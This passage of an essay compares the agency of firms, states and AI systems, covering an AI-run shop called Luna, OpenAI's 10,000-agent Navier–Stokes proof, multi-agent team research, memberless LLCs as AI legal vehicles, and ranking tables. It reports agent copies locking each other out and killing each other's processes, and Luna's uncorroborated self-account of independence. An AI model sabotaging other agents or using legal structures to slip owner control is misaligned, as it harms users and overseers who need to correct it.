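Andon Labs said that the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. But Luna could act on it once people told it to search, so the text had evidently survived and Luna had failed to retrieve it. Nothing in Luna's daily work prompted it to open the file, whereas people who forget a rule at work are often reminded of it by the situation it covers, as when a manager finds the shop still locked at eleven and remembers that there is a policy on lateness.

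The instruction to make a profit probably wasn't affected in the same way, because developers normally include such an instruction in the model's input at every step. The rules that an agent makes for itself are more easily lost. A plan consists largely of such rules, so an agent can keep its final goal for months and still plan poorly.

West Germany's agreement of 1953 was also a rule about what to do if something happened, and it worked after 37 years. German ministers didn't have to remember it on their own, because the bondholders had good reason to remind them. In organisations, many people share the remembering, and some of them lose money if the others forget. At Andon Market, by contrast, the employee who kept breaking the rule knew best how often it had been broken.

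Forgetting may not fully explain why Luna tolerated lateness. An agent can work out without a handbook that a shop sells nothing while it is locked, and Luna knew about the lateness, since it gave warnings. Perhaps its training had inclined it to be nice, as Anthropic suspected of Claudius. Luna may also have been repeating its own earlier behaviour. Menon and colleagues found that some models continue whatever behaviour is already in their record, and each late arrival that Luna let pass added another example of leniency.

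The intervention can't separate these explanations, because Andon Labs both sent Luna back to the rule and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Coming from Luna's owner, that question was a fairly obvious hint to consider dismissal. If Andon Labs had only asked Luna to reread the handbook, a recommendation to dismiss would have been much better evidence that memory was the problem. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, drew the modest conclusion that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) also quotes Andon Labs cautioning that this was a single event and that it had to remind Luna to act.

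A calendar reminder would probably have prevented the problem, just as a checklist improved Claudius's prices. The agent's planning has improved if it sets the reminder itself, but if Andon Labs has to notice and fill each gap, Andon Labs is doing much of the planning.

Luna's notes matter even more because the model behind the name changes. Stan says that it was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed says Claude Opus 4.8, while the screen in KQED's December photograph shows Claude Fable 5.2. "Luna" refers to a role more than to a particular model. Each new model takes over the accounts, the stock and its predecessor's notes. A person who inherited a shop would take these over too, but could usually ask the staff how things were done before and would remember the answers.

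### Is it a stunt?

Critics claim that the shops exist for publicity and that people are really running them. Barmann, for example, calls Andon Market a store with no clear purpose except to market the company behind it, and thinks that people led Luna to the dismissal.

The first is largely right. Andon Labs uses these experiments to promote itself, and in September it opened Pion, the platform behind them, to outside users. Andon Market's website advertises its coverage in the *New York Times*. Even the failures are useful to the company, because mistakes like the café's order of 120 eggs when it had no stove attract more attention than correct orders do. Much of what is known about both businesses also comes from Andon Labs, which chose what to publish.

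But an experiment can be real even if it is also good publicity. The best evidence on the second claim comes from an employee whom Pirate Wires interviewed in the shop. He called it the easiest job he had ever had and his boss "a damn near non-entity". If people at Andon Labs had been quietly managing the shop, he would presumably have noticed. They would also probably not have tolerated 17 late arrivals or months without a profit.

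Luna has answered the critics in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a response to somebody who had asked for logs showing which decisions were human. Luna writes that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or a strategic question is unclear. It gives some examples, such as orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards. Full logs would be much more convincing, because an agent's account of its own independence is weak evidence, particularly when it also advertises the shop.

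The agents seem to make the everyday decisions, and people make the ones that are hard to undo. Many human shop managers work under the same arrangement, but they would rarely need head office to ask them whether there was a policy on lateness.

### The name on the lease

Luna legally owns nothing, although Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and attributes a quotation to "Luna, Owner". The lease and the employees' contracts are in Andon Labs' name, and the contracts guarantee the employees' pay. Andon Labs says it arranged this so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

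Luna can still place a binding order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which California and nearly every other US state have adopted, software can form a contract that binds the person or company using it, even if no person reviewed what the software did. Courts have also held companies responsible for their software's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

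Fourie distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create them by one's own acts. A newborn baby has legal personhood but hardly any legal agency, since it can inherit a house but can't sell it. Luna is nearly the reverse, because its acts create duties every day, but all of them fall on Andon Labs.

Fourie also separates legal agency from moral agency, following Kant's distinction between acting as duty requires, for whatever reason, and acting because duty requires it. Contract law mostly concerns the outward act, so a corporation can be a legal agent while philosophers still argue over whether it is a moral one. The same could in principle be true of an AI system. Fourie regards legal agency for AI as controversial but worth considering where nobody can trace a system's behaviour to a particular human decision. Such agency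 would add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it.

It is unclear how a court could penalize Luna, since any fine would come out of Andon Labs' $100,000. Fourie replies that employees remain legal agents in their own right while they work for a company. But employees have bank accounts and can go to prison, so the comparison helps only if an AI system also has something of its own to lose. Luna's case doesn't require treating an AI system as a legal agent, because a responsible company is easy to identify.

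### A company with no members

In 2014, the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed that software could get most of the benefits of personhood without any new law, by using a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC is a kind of US company whose owners are called members and whose rules come mostly from a private agreement.

1. A person sets up an LLC and is its only member.
2. The LLC's agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides.
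3. The person puts money into the LLC and then leaves, so that it has no members.

The program controls a legal person without becoming one, and through it can own property, hire staff and sue. If Andon Labs had done this with Luna, the lease would be in the LLC's name and Andon Labs would not be there to remind Luna about the handbook.

The obvious objection is that an LLC with no members is supposed to dissolve after 90 days under the model statute on which many states base their law. Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can override. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, replied in 2018 that this reading stretches the statutes far beyond what legislators intended, and that courts would be unlikely to accept it. He seems right about the courts, although if two LLCs owned each other, each would at least have a member. Lynn LoPucki, also writing in 2018, thought the method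 could work and was alarmed by it, because the threat of prison can't deter a company with no people in it.

The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have ruled out personhood for AI, in laws that also cover things such as animals or bodies of water. These laws don't clearly block Bayern's method, because the legal person there is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to blocking it, because it would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director or manager. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every director of a corporation to be a human being, but that rule doesn't apply to LLCs.

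Legal standing affects the grades mainly because it affects autonomy. Andon Labs can close the shop, replace Luna's model or take away Luna's card at any time. Anyone who wanted to do the same to a company without members would need to go through a court.

### The AI-managed business's profile

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low to medium | The manager works towards opening and running a business, but buys things it can't use and tolerated months of lateness that cost it sales |
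| Autonomy | Medium | It chooses stock, prices and staff without approval, but Andon Labs holds the lease, can replace the manager and had to prompt the dismissal |
| Adaptability | Low to medium | It corrects a mistake when staff point it out, but may repeat it once the record is out of view |
| Efficacy | Low | It has a few staff and few customers, and its card and contracts depend on Andon Labs |
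| Planning horizon | Short | It can take a shop from an empty room to opening day, but lost track of its own staff rules within months |
| Generality | Medium | It handles branding, hiring, permits and purchasing, with very uneven skill and all for one small business |

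## Thousands of AI agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, all running the same model, had worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is one of seven in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a $1 million prize each since 2000.

For grading, the team consists of the agents, their tools and the messages they exchanged. OpenAI's staff are its principal and count as outsiders.

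### Eighty-eight hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move, and the prize problem is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The agents proved that it doesn't always stay smooth. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

People chose the problem. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They had a new model in training that was unusually good at mathematics, so they assigned it all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a saved copy of the internet.

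Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Some groups got the two versions in which flows stay smooth, and others got the two in which flows can break down.

A team of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and showed them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received this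 help, and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. OpenAI hasn't said how the agents within a group divided the work, checked it or settled disagreements.

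According to its figures, the agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With 10,000 agents, that is roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent, or three messages an hour, so they seem to have worked alone most of the time. Ten thousand agents also form about 50 million pairs, so most pairs never communicated directly unless many messages went to large numbers of agents at once.

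Quanta Magazine traces part of the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns by combining an infinite series of well-behaved solutions. Their method still needed a force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had also picked up a research direction from their unpublished work (Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports both sides). OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the model. The answer affects how original the team of agents was, but matters less for whether it could pursue a goal, since human mathematicians also build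 on other people's methods.

### One agent, many agents or one program?

Every agent ran the same model, so in terms of parameters the team was a single program running 10,000 times. But each copy had its own text and followed its own approach. Each was an agent to about the same degree as the coding agent that looks for a fault in a payment page.

OpenAI's effort as a whole doesn't look like a group agent with aims and views of its own. Some groups were trying to show that flows stay smooth and others that they break down, so we can't attribute a single view about fluids to all of them together. Giving them different versions of the problem was a sensible plan, like having several teams develop the same component of the Polaris missile, but it was the plan of OpenAI's staff.

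The group that found the proof is a better candidate for agency. Its members had a common goal and shared what they found. The work also continued after staff changed the model behind the agents, just as a manufacturer would keep ordering steel after replacing its whole purchasing department.

Miehling and colleagues argue that a system of fairly simple agents can have agency as a whole. They ask whether the system acts towards an objective, represents what its actions lead to, and changes its behaviour when the same actions start to have different results. The Navier–Stokes effort changed course when the Euler proof arrived, but people made that change and decided when ideas should pass between groups.

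The voting paradox that supports group agency for committees does little to support it here. A tenure board has to combine its members' opinions, but a group looking for a proof needs only one valid proof, however many members doubted that it would work. OpenAI hasn't said how many agents contributed to the final argument. If five wrote it while the other 9,995 explored dead ends, the group was more like a search party than a single agent.

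A project at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, is a clearer case because its structure is public. Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases* how thousands of agents worked on a web browser for a week without human intervention. A "root planner" was responsible for the whole job. It split the job into tasks and gave large parts to subplanners, which did the same with their parts. Workers carried out the tasks on their own copies of the code, with no information about the larger system.

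Cursor's worker agents built a browser although none of them had that goal, much as Intel's planners moved the company out of memory chips one wafer at a time. Moen might reply that the root planner had the goal, so it was a dictator and there was no separate group agent. But the root planner wrote no code and didn't know which workers took its tasks, so its plans explain only part of what the system built.

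The Navier–Stokes team was therefore certainly many agents. The successful group may also have been a single agent for a few days, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about how the group worked for anyone to say so with confidence.

### When a team does better than one agent

The proof doesn't show that solving the problem required 10,000 agents, because OpenAI hasn't reported what a smaller team would have done with the same amount of computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports comparisons of this kind for much smaller teams, covering 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation with nine models from 2025.

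One arrangement was a single agent. In the other four, the agents worked separately and had their answers joined, took assignments from a coordinator, debated as equals, or had both a coordinator and some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget. The changes in the table are relative, so −50% means the team succeeded half as often as the single agent.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
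|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Running commands on a computer | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits easily into parts. One agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator combines the results. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the supplies and a third do the crafting, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The team used much of its budget on messages.

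Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, though office tasks were a partial exception. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

Errors spread most when nobody checked the agents' work. Kim and colleagues give an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents working separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, compared with 1 for a single agent. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused, based on the agents' records, rather than the increase in wrong answers. Separate agents failed 63 per cent of the time, teams with a coordinator 54 per cent and single agents 53 per cent, so the coordinator made up for nearly all of the damage but on average didn't make the team better than one agent.

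*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. When both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning, the single agents did as well as the teams or better, unless they had trouble using the information they were given. Many of the gains other researchers have reported for teams may therefore come from using more tokens.

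Using more tokens can still be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues found that each agent had too few tokens left for reasoning once a team grew beyond three or four, but their teams shared an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. Each agent on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 2,700 times that many. A single agent writing 100 tokens a second would have needed about 41 years to write all 130 billion tokens. The problem also suited a team because agents could try many approaches at once, and a dead end for one didn't spoil the others' work.

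Searching software for security flaws has the same advantage. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside those sections, and within them the two methods were about equally efficient. Coordination seems to have helped mainly by letting the agents choose where to search and specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

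No general rule gives the best team size. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested 1 to 32 agents on web development and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But total token use kept rising as the teams grew, and token counts measure how much the agents wrote, not how good the websites were.

### Why teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the records of seven popular systems for running agent teams and identified 14 kinds of failure. About 44 per cent of failures came from the design of the system, 32 per cent from agents working at cross purposes and 24 per cent from poor checking of results. They argue that better models won't be enough without better organisation. The models they tested are now old, but Cursor had similar trouble with newer ones.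 When Lin gave 20 agents equal roles and a shared file for claiming tasks, they waited so long for access to the file that they did only as much work as one to three agents. They also avoided the difficult tasks. Having some agents plan and others carry out the work solved most of these problems.

In a harder project at Anthropic, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create an online fantasy game. All the games were bad, and appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents running the oldest models wrote conflicting changes and abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

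Agents can also fail to use information that other agents have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in forecasting, where agents who criticised one another's answers talked a minority out of a correct view.

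### Staff that can be copied

Human committees make this mistake too. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, sometimes more frequently. But an AI team differs from a firm in how it gets its members and how similar those members are.

Intel took twelve years to grow to 15,900 employees. OpenAI assembled 10,000 AI agents, all capable mathematicians, within days by copying one, and moved them from problem to problem without relocating or retraining them. The agents needed no pay, but the computing was expensive. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens they wrote across all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the actual cost at several million dollars.

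The agents had no careers or departments to protect either, unlike the officials who spent days arguing over whose pilot should fly over Cuba. But even copies of one model can apparently fight over shared work when their instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different language without mentioning the others. The copies soon began locking one another out and killing one another's processes. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all.

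Their similarity causes a different problem. When 30 agents started on an early version of the fantasy game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. A shared choice of name is only a nuisance, but copies may also share a blind spot. The Navy's four Polaris teams were a safe bet only if their chances were independent. Suppose there is a probability *s* that a problem falls into a blind spot that every copy shares, and that each copy otherwise has a probability *p* of solving it. The chance that at least one of *n* copies succeeds is then:

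(1 − *s*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*]

With *s* at 20 per cent and *p* at one half, four copies have a 75 per cent chance of success and 10,000 copies have an 80 per cent chance. Adding more copies can't raise the chance above 80 per cent. OpenAI's staff may have reduced this problem by giving groups different versions and encouraging different approaches. Human researchers naturally vary in their approaches to some extent because they have different teachers and tastes.

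A firm also keeps its staff after a success. Intel's engineers could use what they had learned from making memory chips to make microprocessors. An AI team usually dissolves when its task ends, leaving its results, any saved records and perhaps some training data for the next model.

### The agent team's profile

These grades are for a large team of agents running on one of the best models of late 2026, and are based mainly on the Navier–Stokes and Cursor projects.

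| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Medium to high | A team can pursue one assigned goal for days, even through a change of model, but its members may work at cross purposes |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | Cursor's agents worked for a week without intervention, but people set the goal, and OpenAI's staff also redirected the agents along the way |
| Adaptability | Medium | It can try many approaches at once, but its members may share blind spots, and it usually dissolves before it can use what it has learned |
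| Efficacy | Medium | It can solve a famous problem or write a browser, but it depends on computers and permissions that others control |
| Planning horizon | Short to medium | It can connect the work of thousands of agents for several days, but has no lasting organisation to carry out a plan over years |
| Generality | High but uneven | It can work on mathematics, finance and security, but gains little or loses on tasks that it can't divide |

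## Comparing and ranking the six cases

We can put the six profiles in one table by turning each grade into a number. Low or short is 1, medium is 2, high or long is 3, and very high or very long is 4. Grades that fall between two levels get the midpoint, so "medium to high" is 2.5. A 0 would mean none. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel built their autonomy scale in a similar way, by adapting the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

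The grades are judgements based on the cases. Another reader of the same evidence could easily set several of them half a grade higher or lower, and some of the comparisons below would then no longer hold.

| | Small firm | Large corporation | State | Single AI agent | AI-managed business | AI team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 2: clear aims, uneven initiative | 3: budgets and law favour profit | 2.5: one aim in a crisis, rival agencies | 2.5: holds assigned goals, can inherit drift | 1.5: buys things it can't use | 2.5: one assigned goal for days |
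| Autonomy | 3: no boss | 2.5: outsiders can veto some acts | 3: no other state has a veto | 1.5: others set the task | 2: runs the shop, but its owner can replace it | 1.5: staff set and redirect the work |
| Adaptability | 2: can change fast, rarely does | 2: changes late but thoroughly | 2: leaders adapt, manuals don't | 2: quick within a task, keeps little | 1.5: may repeat mistakes | 2: many approaches, shared blind spots |
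| Efficacy | 1: local customers | 3: factories and thousands of staff | 4: taxes and armed forces | 1.5: borrowed tools and accounts | 1: few customers | 2: a famous proof, borrowed computers |
| Planning horizon | 1: weeks of cash | 3: projects that take years | 4: promises that last decades | 1: about a day of connected work | 1: loses track of its own rules | 1.5: several days of joint work |
| Generality | 1: one trade | 2: many skills, one industry | 4: courts, armies, pensions | 3: many fields, uneven skill | 2: every job in one small business | 3: many fields, if the work divides |

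### Who leads on each criterion

The corporation scores highest on goal-directedness, but only by half a grade, and the kind of evidence differs between cases. Researchers have tried to push AI agents off their goals, but nobody has run that experiment on Intel. The corporation falls short of a 4 because the supermarket chains forgo profit they could make. The state's 2.5 may be too high, since it is based on thirteen days when the government was unusually united.

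The small firm and the state tie on autonomy. A hairdresser can get the same grade as the United States because the criterion is who can direct or veto an agent's decisions, however small those decisions are. But the hairdresser has to obey laws that the state makes and can change, so 2.5 would also be a reasonable grade for the small firm. It is more certain that the three AI cases come last, because in each of them somebody else chose the job.

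No single case leads on adaptability. Five of the six have a 2, but for different reasons. An AI agent can change its approach within seconds and then lose what it learned when the task ends. A state may take years to change a law, but the new law stays in force after its drafters have retired. Speed of change and retention might deserve separate grades.

The state's lead on efficacy is the safest result in the table. A half-grade change in either direction would not affect it, because a state with a navy can do far more than an actor with a payment card.

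The state also leads on planning horizon, though its grade of 4 is based on its best performances, and most government plans last far less than 37 years. The AI grades here will probably go out of date first. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would go from 27 hours to about 2,000, a working year, in just under two years. But doing well on METR's tasks is a different skill from remembering a staff handbook in a quiet shop.

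The state also clearly leads on generality, but it does so by employing specialists, such as tax inspectors and naval officers. The AI agent scores 3 with a single model. If we graded the generality of each entity's smallest working part, the AI agent would probably score higher than the state.

### Six pairs that need no weights

Dung's rule ranks one entity above another only when it dominates the other, meaning that it is never behind and is ahead on at least one criterion. The six cases form fifteen pairs, and the rule settles six of them:

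- the state dominates the small firm, the single AI agent, the AI-managed business and the AI team;
- the large corporation dominates the AI-managed business;
- the AI team dominates the single AI agent.

Leaving out efficacy, as some readers will want to after the case of the paralysed planner, changes none of these results.

Most of these dominance relations are fragile because they depend on ties. The state only equals the AI agent and the AI team on goal-directedness, so it would no longer dominate either if we marked it down to 2 for an ordinary year in which its agencies pursue conflicting goals. Grading speed of adaptation separately would probably end its dominance over both of them and over the small firm. The AI team's position is also doubtful, since teams did worse than single agents on tasks whose steps had to be done in order. A team could avoid that by letting one member do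 the whole job, but then it would hardly be working as a team.

The state and the AI-managed business are the only pair without a tie on any criterion. The state is ahead on all six, and it would remain dominant if any one grade moved by half a point.

A more important near miss is the corporation, which scores at least as high as the small firm on everything except autonomy, where the small firm is half a grade ahead. Anyone who gives the salon 2.5 for autonomy because it has to obey the law should conclude, without qualification, that Intel has more agency than the salon.

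### Two sets of weights

Ranking the other nine pairs requires weighting the criteria. If autonomy counts for half of the total and the other five criteria for a tenth each, the small firm scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 2.2. In a second weighting, generality counts for half instead.

| | Autonomy counts for half | Generality counts for half |
|---|---|---|
| State | 3.15 (1st) | 3.55 (1st) |
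| Large corporation | 2.55 (2nd) | 2.35 (joint 3rd) |
| Small firm | 2.20 (3rd) | 1.40 (6th) |
| AI team | 1.85 (4th) | 2.45 (2nd) |
| Single AI agent | 1.75 (5th) | 2.35 (joint 3rd) |
| AI-managed business | 1.70 (6th) | 1.70 (5th) |

The small firm falls from third place to last, and the AI team overtakes Intel. Both sets of weights are defensible, since someone deciding whom to hold responsible for a decision might care most about autonomy, while someone deciding what work to delegate might care most about generality.

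The state ranks first in both columns. Only the corporation can overtake it, because the state scores at least as high as the other four cases on every criterion. The corporation moves ahead only if goal-directedness counts for more than 64 per cent of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other five criteria. The small firm and the single AI agent are much closer to each other. The AI agent ranks higher when all six criteria count equally, but the small firm passes it once autonomy counts for more than about 29 per cent.

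### Can the grades be added at all?

A weighted total treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but nobody has shown that the steps are equal. Someone who thinks the lower grades of generality lie close together, far below running a country, could relabel 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 4. This would keep the order on that criterion the same, but with equal weights the AI agent's total would drop from 11.5 to 9.9, just below the small firm's 10.

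Other concepts raise the same problem. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) gives the example of "democratic", which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties, independent courts and more. Some dimensions of such a concept may be measurable in units, while others only allow cases to be ranked. Agency seems to have both kinds. One planning horizon can be twice as long as another, but it's hard to say what being twice as autonomous would mean.

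One remedy is to use only the order of the entities on each criterion. Each entity gets a point for every other entity it beats on each criterion, and the total is its Borda score. The state then has 22 points, the corporation 18, the AI team 12, the single AI agent 8, the small firm 6 and the AI-managed business 3. Equal weights give the same order. But Borda scores depend on which cases are in the table. Adding three businesses that were slightly less autonomous than the small firm, and very weak on every other criterion, would put the small firm ahead of the single AI agent, even though neither had changed.

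Formal results also count against combining such scales. In *Multidimensional welfare aggregation*, List showed that if the dimensions of a person's welfare can't be compared with one another, then under conditions like those of Arrow's theorem on voting, a single dimension determines the result. Applied to the table, that would mean ranking the six cases by one dimension alone, such as autonomy. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved a related impossibility theorem for dimensions measured on different kinds of scale. Hedden and Nebel reply that this theorem relies on too strict an idea of how measurement limits aggregation. They don't offer an alternative method, and suspect that no single method suits every concept.

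The remaining choice is between a composite index and dominance, as it is for economists who compare the welfare of whole populations. *Value driven multidimensional welfare analysis* (Argyris, 2023) explains that a composite index can rank everything, but the result may be highly sensitive to the formula. Dominance needs no formula but leaves many pairs unranked. For agency, leaving nine pairs unranked seems better than using totals whose order somebody could reverse by relabelling a column.

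### Agents inside agents

The table also treats the six cases as separate, but they can overlap. An AI agent may do a firm's accounts, and the firm operates under a state's laws. When Mona ordered eggs for the café, the order was an act of the AI agent, of the café and, legally, of Andon Labs, so adding up their efficacy would count the same order three times.

This makes it hard to say how much of the world's agency belongs to whom. The AI safety researcher Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, imagines that people have 60 per cent of it, corporations 20 per cent and states 20 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, but any such split has to count each act only once. Presumably the 60 per cent covers what people do on their own behalf, and a tax inspector's work counts towards the state's share. But the inspector decides whose accounts to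 look at first, and it isn't obvious whether that decision should count as the inspector's or the state's.

Kulveit uses the term "hierarchical agency" for agents made up of other agents, where it is useful to take the intentional stance towards both the whole and the parts. Kulveit thinks the study of hierarchical agency is where the study of conflict was before game theory, with many scattered insights but no good mathematics. The mathematics should describe a company and its employees as the same kind of object, and allow the company to have different beliefs and goals from its employees, including goals about the employees, such as making them more loyal.

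Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, have made a start on this. They count a group as an agent if a simpler model, with the group as a single rational chooser, correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on its members. In their simulation, five countries with 1,000 citizens between them vote on how much to pollute. Each citizen's wellbeing is

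*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The simpler model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent that has a formula of the same shape. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and checked how well the simpler model predicted the new pollution levels. They compared its errors with those of a forecast that nothing would change.

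| How each country decides | Reduction in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a scheme designed to make honest voting pay | 95.0% |
| The median voter's choice | 88.6% |
| The choice of one citizen picked at random | −9.3% |

So the same citizens can form something very like an agent or nothing like one, depending on the decision rule. A random dictator fails to produce an agent because the country's aim depends on who is picked. A permanent dictator would make the country easy to predict, but Moen would say that the agent is then just the dictator. A state whose choice between a blockade and a bombing raid depends on who won the last election is somewhere in between. However, this is a toy model, presented as a proof of concept, and nobody has fitted one to a real government.

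They also analyse a type of learning program with two parts. The "actor" picks the action the "critic" rates highest, and the critic only tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part tries to maximise reward, but together they do. This is a clearer case than Intel's drift out of memory chips because one can prove that the whole has a goal that neither part has.

The philosopher Manuel DeLanda has a cruder test for real organisations. As *Ogregores and Agency (Greenbriar 2)* (2025), a blog post about organisations as agents, describes it, an organisation is the relevant agent if its policies and routines would stay the same with other people in its roles. The plumber's firm fails, since a new plumber might want to expand. Intel's exit seems to pass, because Moore expected any new chief executive to make the same choice. The post's own example is the spending spree on AI data centres,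 which several technology companies joined regardless of who was in charge. But the market may explain that spending better than any one company does, as it may when most American chip-makers left the DRAM market together.

Some philosophers would allow agency at only one level. Fourie recounts that H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals act and answer for their actions, so talk of collective agency is at best shorthand for many individual acts. A participant in the discussion behind the Ogregores post similarly called Congress merely the sum of its members. The post replies that members vote, but only Congress can pass a bill. That settles who did what, but Lewis was concerned with blame, and someone who accepts that Congress passed the bill can still blame only the people who voted for it.

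With AI teams, too, it can be a mistake to look for one responsible individual. *The Hermon Moment* (2026) discusses a group of AI agents that shared a message board and developed conventions and offices. To explain why one of them acted as it did, an observer had to know both its original task and the commitments that other agents had made and passed on. One agent was a major coordinator, but it hadn't written the plan for the whole project, so it would have been wrong to blame it as the ringleader.

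### Does a stronger whole mean weaker parts?

If shares of agency add up to 100 per cent, any gain for corporations is a loss for somebody else. This is true of contests such as lawsuits, which only one side can win, and Kulveit's argument is about such contests. If everybody had a loyal AI representative, a large company would have one too, and could afford to run it on far more computing power. Today a clever person can sometimes outwit a company because the company also relies on human brains. Kulveit expects people to lose that advantage, and adds that a company's AIs could work together more easily than millions of AIs with different owners.

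Actors often gain efficacy at each other's expense, but the other qualities in the table are not in fixed supply. A court system that enforces contracts makes the state more capable and also lets a small firm plan further ahead. The Togo training made owners more persistent, and there is no reason to think it made anyone else less persistent.

A lot depends on how the whole is organised. In Cursor's browser project, the whole achieved a great deal with parts that had very little say. In the voting simulation, the two rules that made a country most like an agent both took account of every citizen's preferences. Kulveit compares individual people in a similar way. Some run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, while others look for arrangements that accommodate most of their motives, and both kinds of people get things done.

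### Artificial agents before AI

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) argues that states and corporations are artificial agents too, and that people have lived with them for centuries. In 1651, the political philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man", a machine built from human parts that was supposed to work whoever ran it, even a fool. Runciman thinks modern states and corporations also resemble machines in that people can copy their design. The same design works in Denmark and South Korea, which otherwise have little in common.

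Runciman says in his first chapter that Hobbes's state isn't really an AI, because it is no cleverer than the people in it. Its advantage is that it can act on a scale no person can. Blake Smith, reviewing Runciman in *Cyborgs Old & New*, is less careful and describes Runciman's states and corporations as "artificial intelligences".

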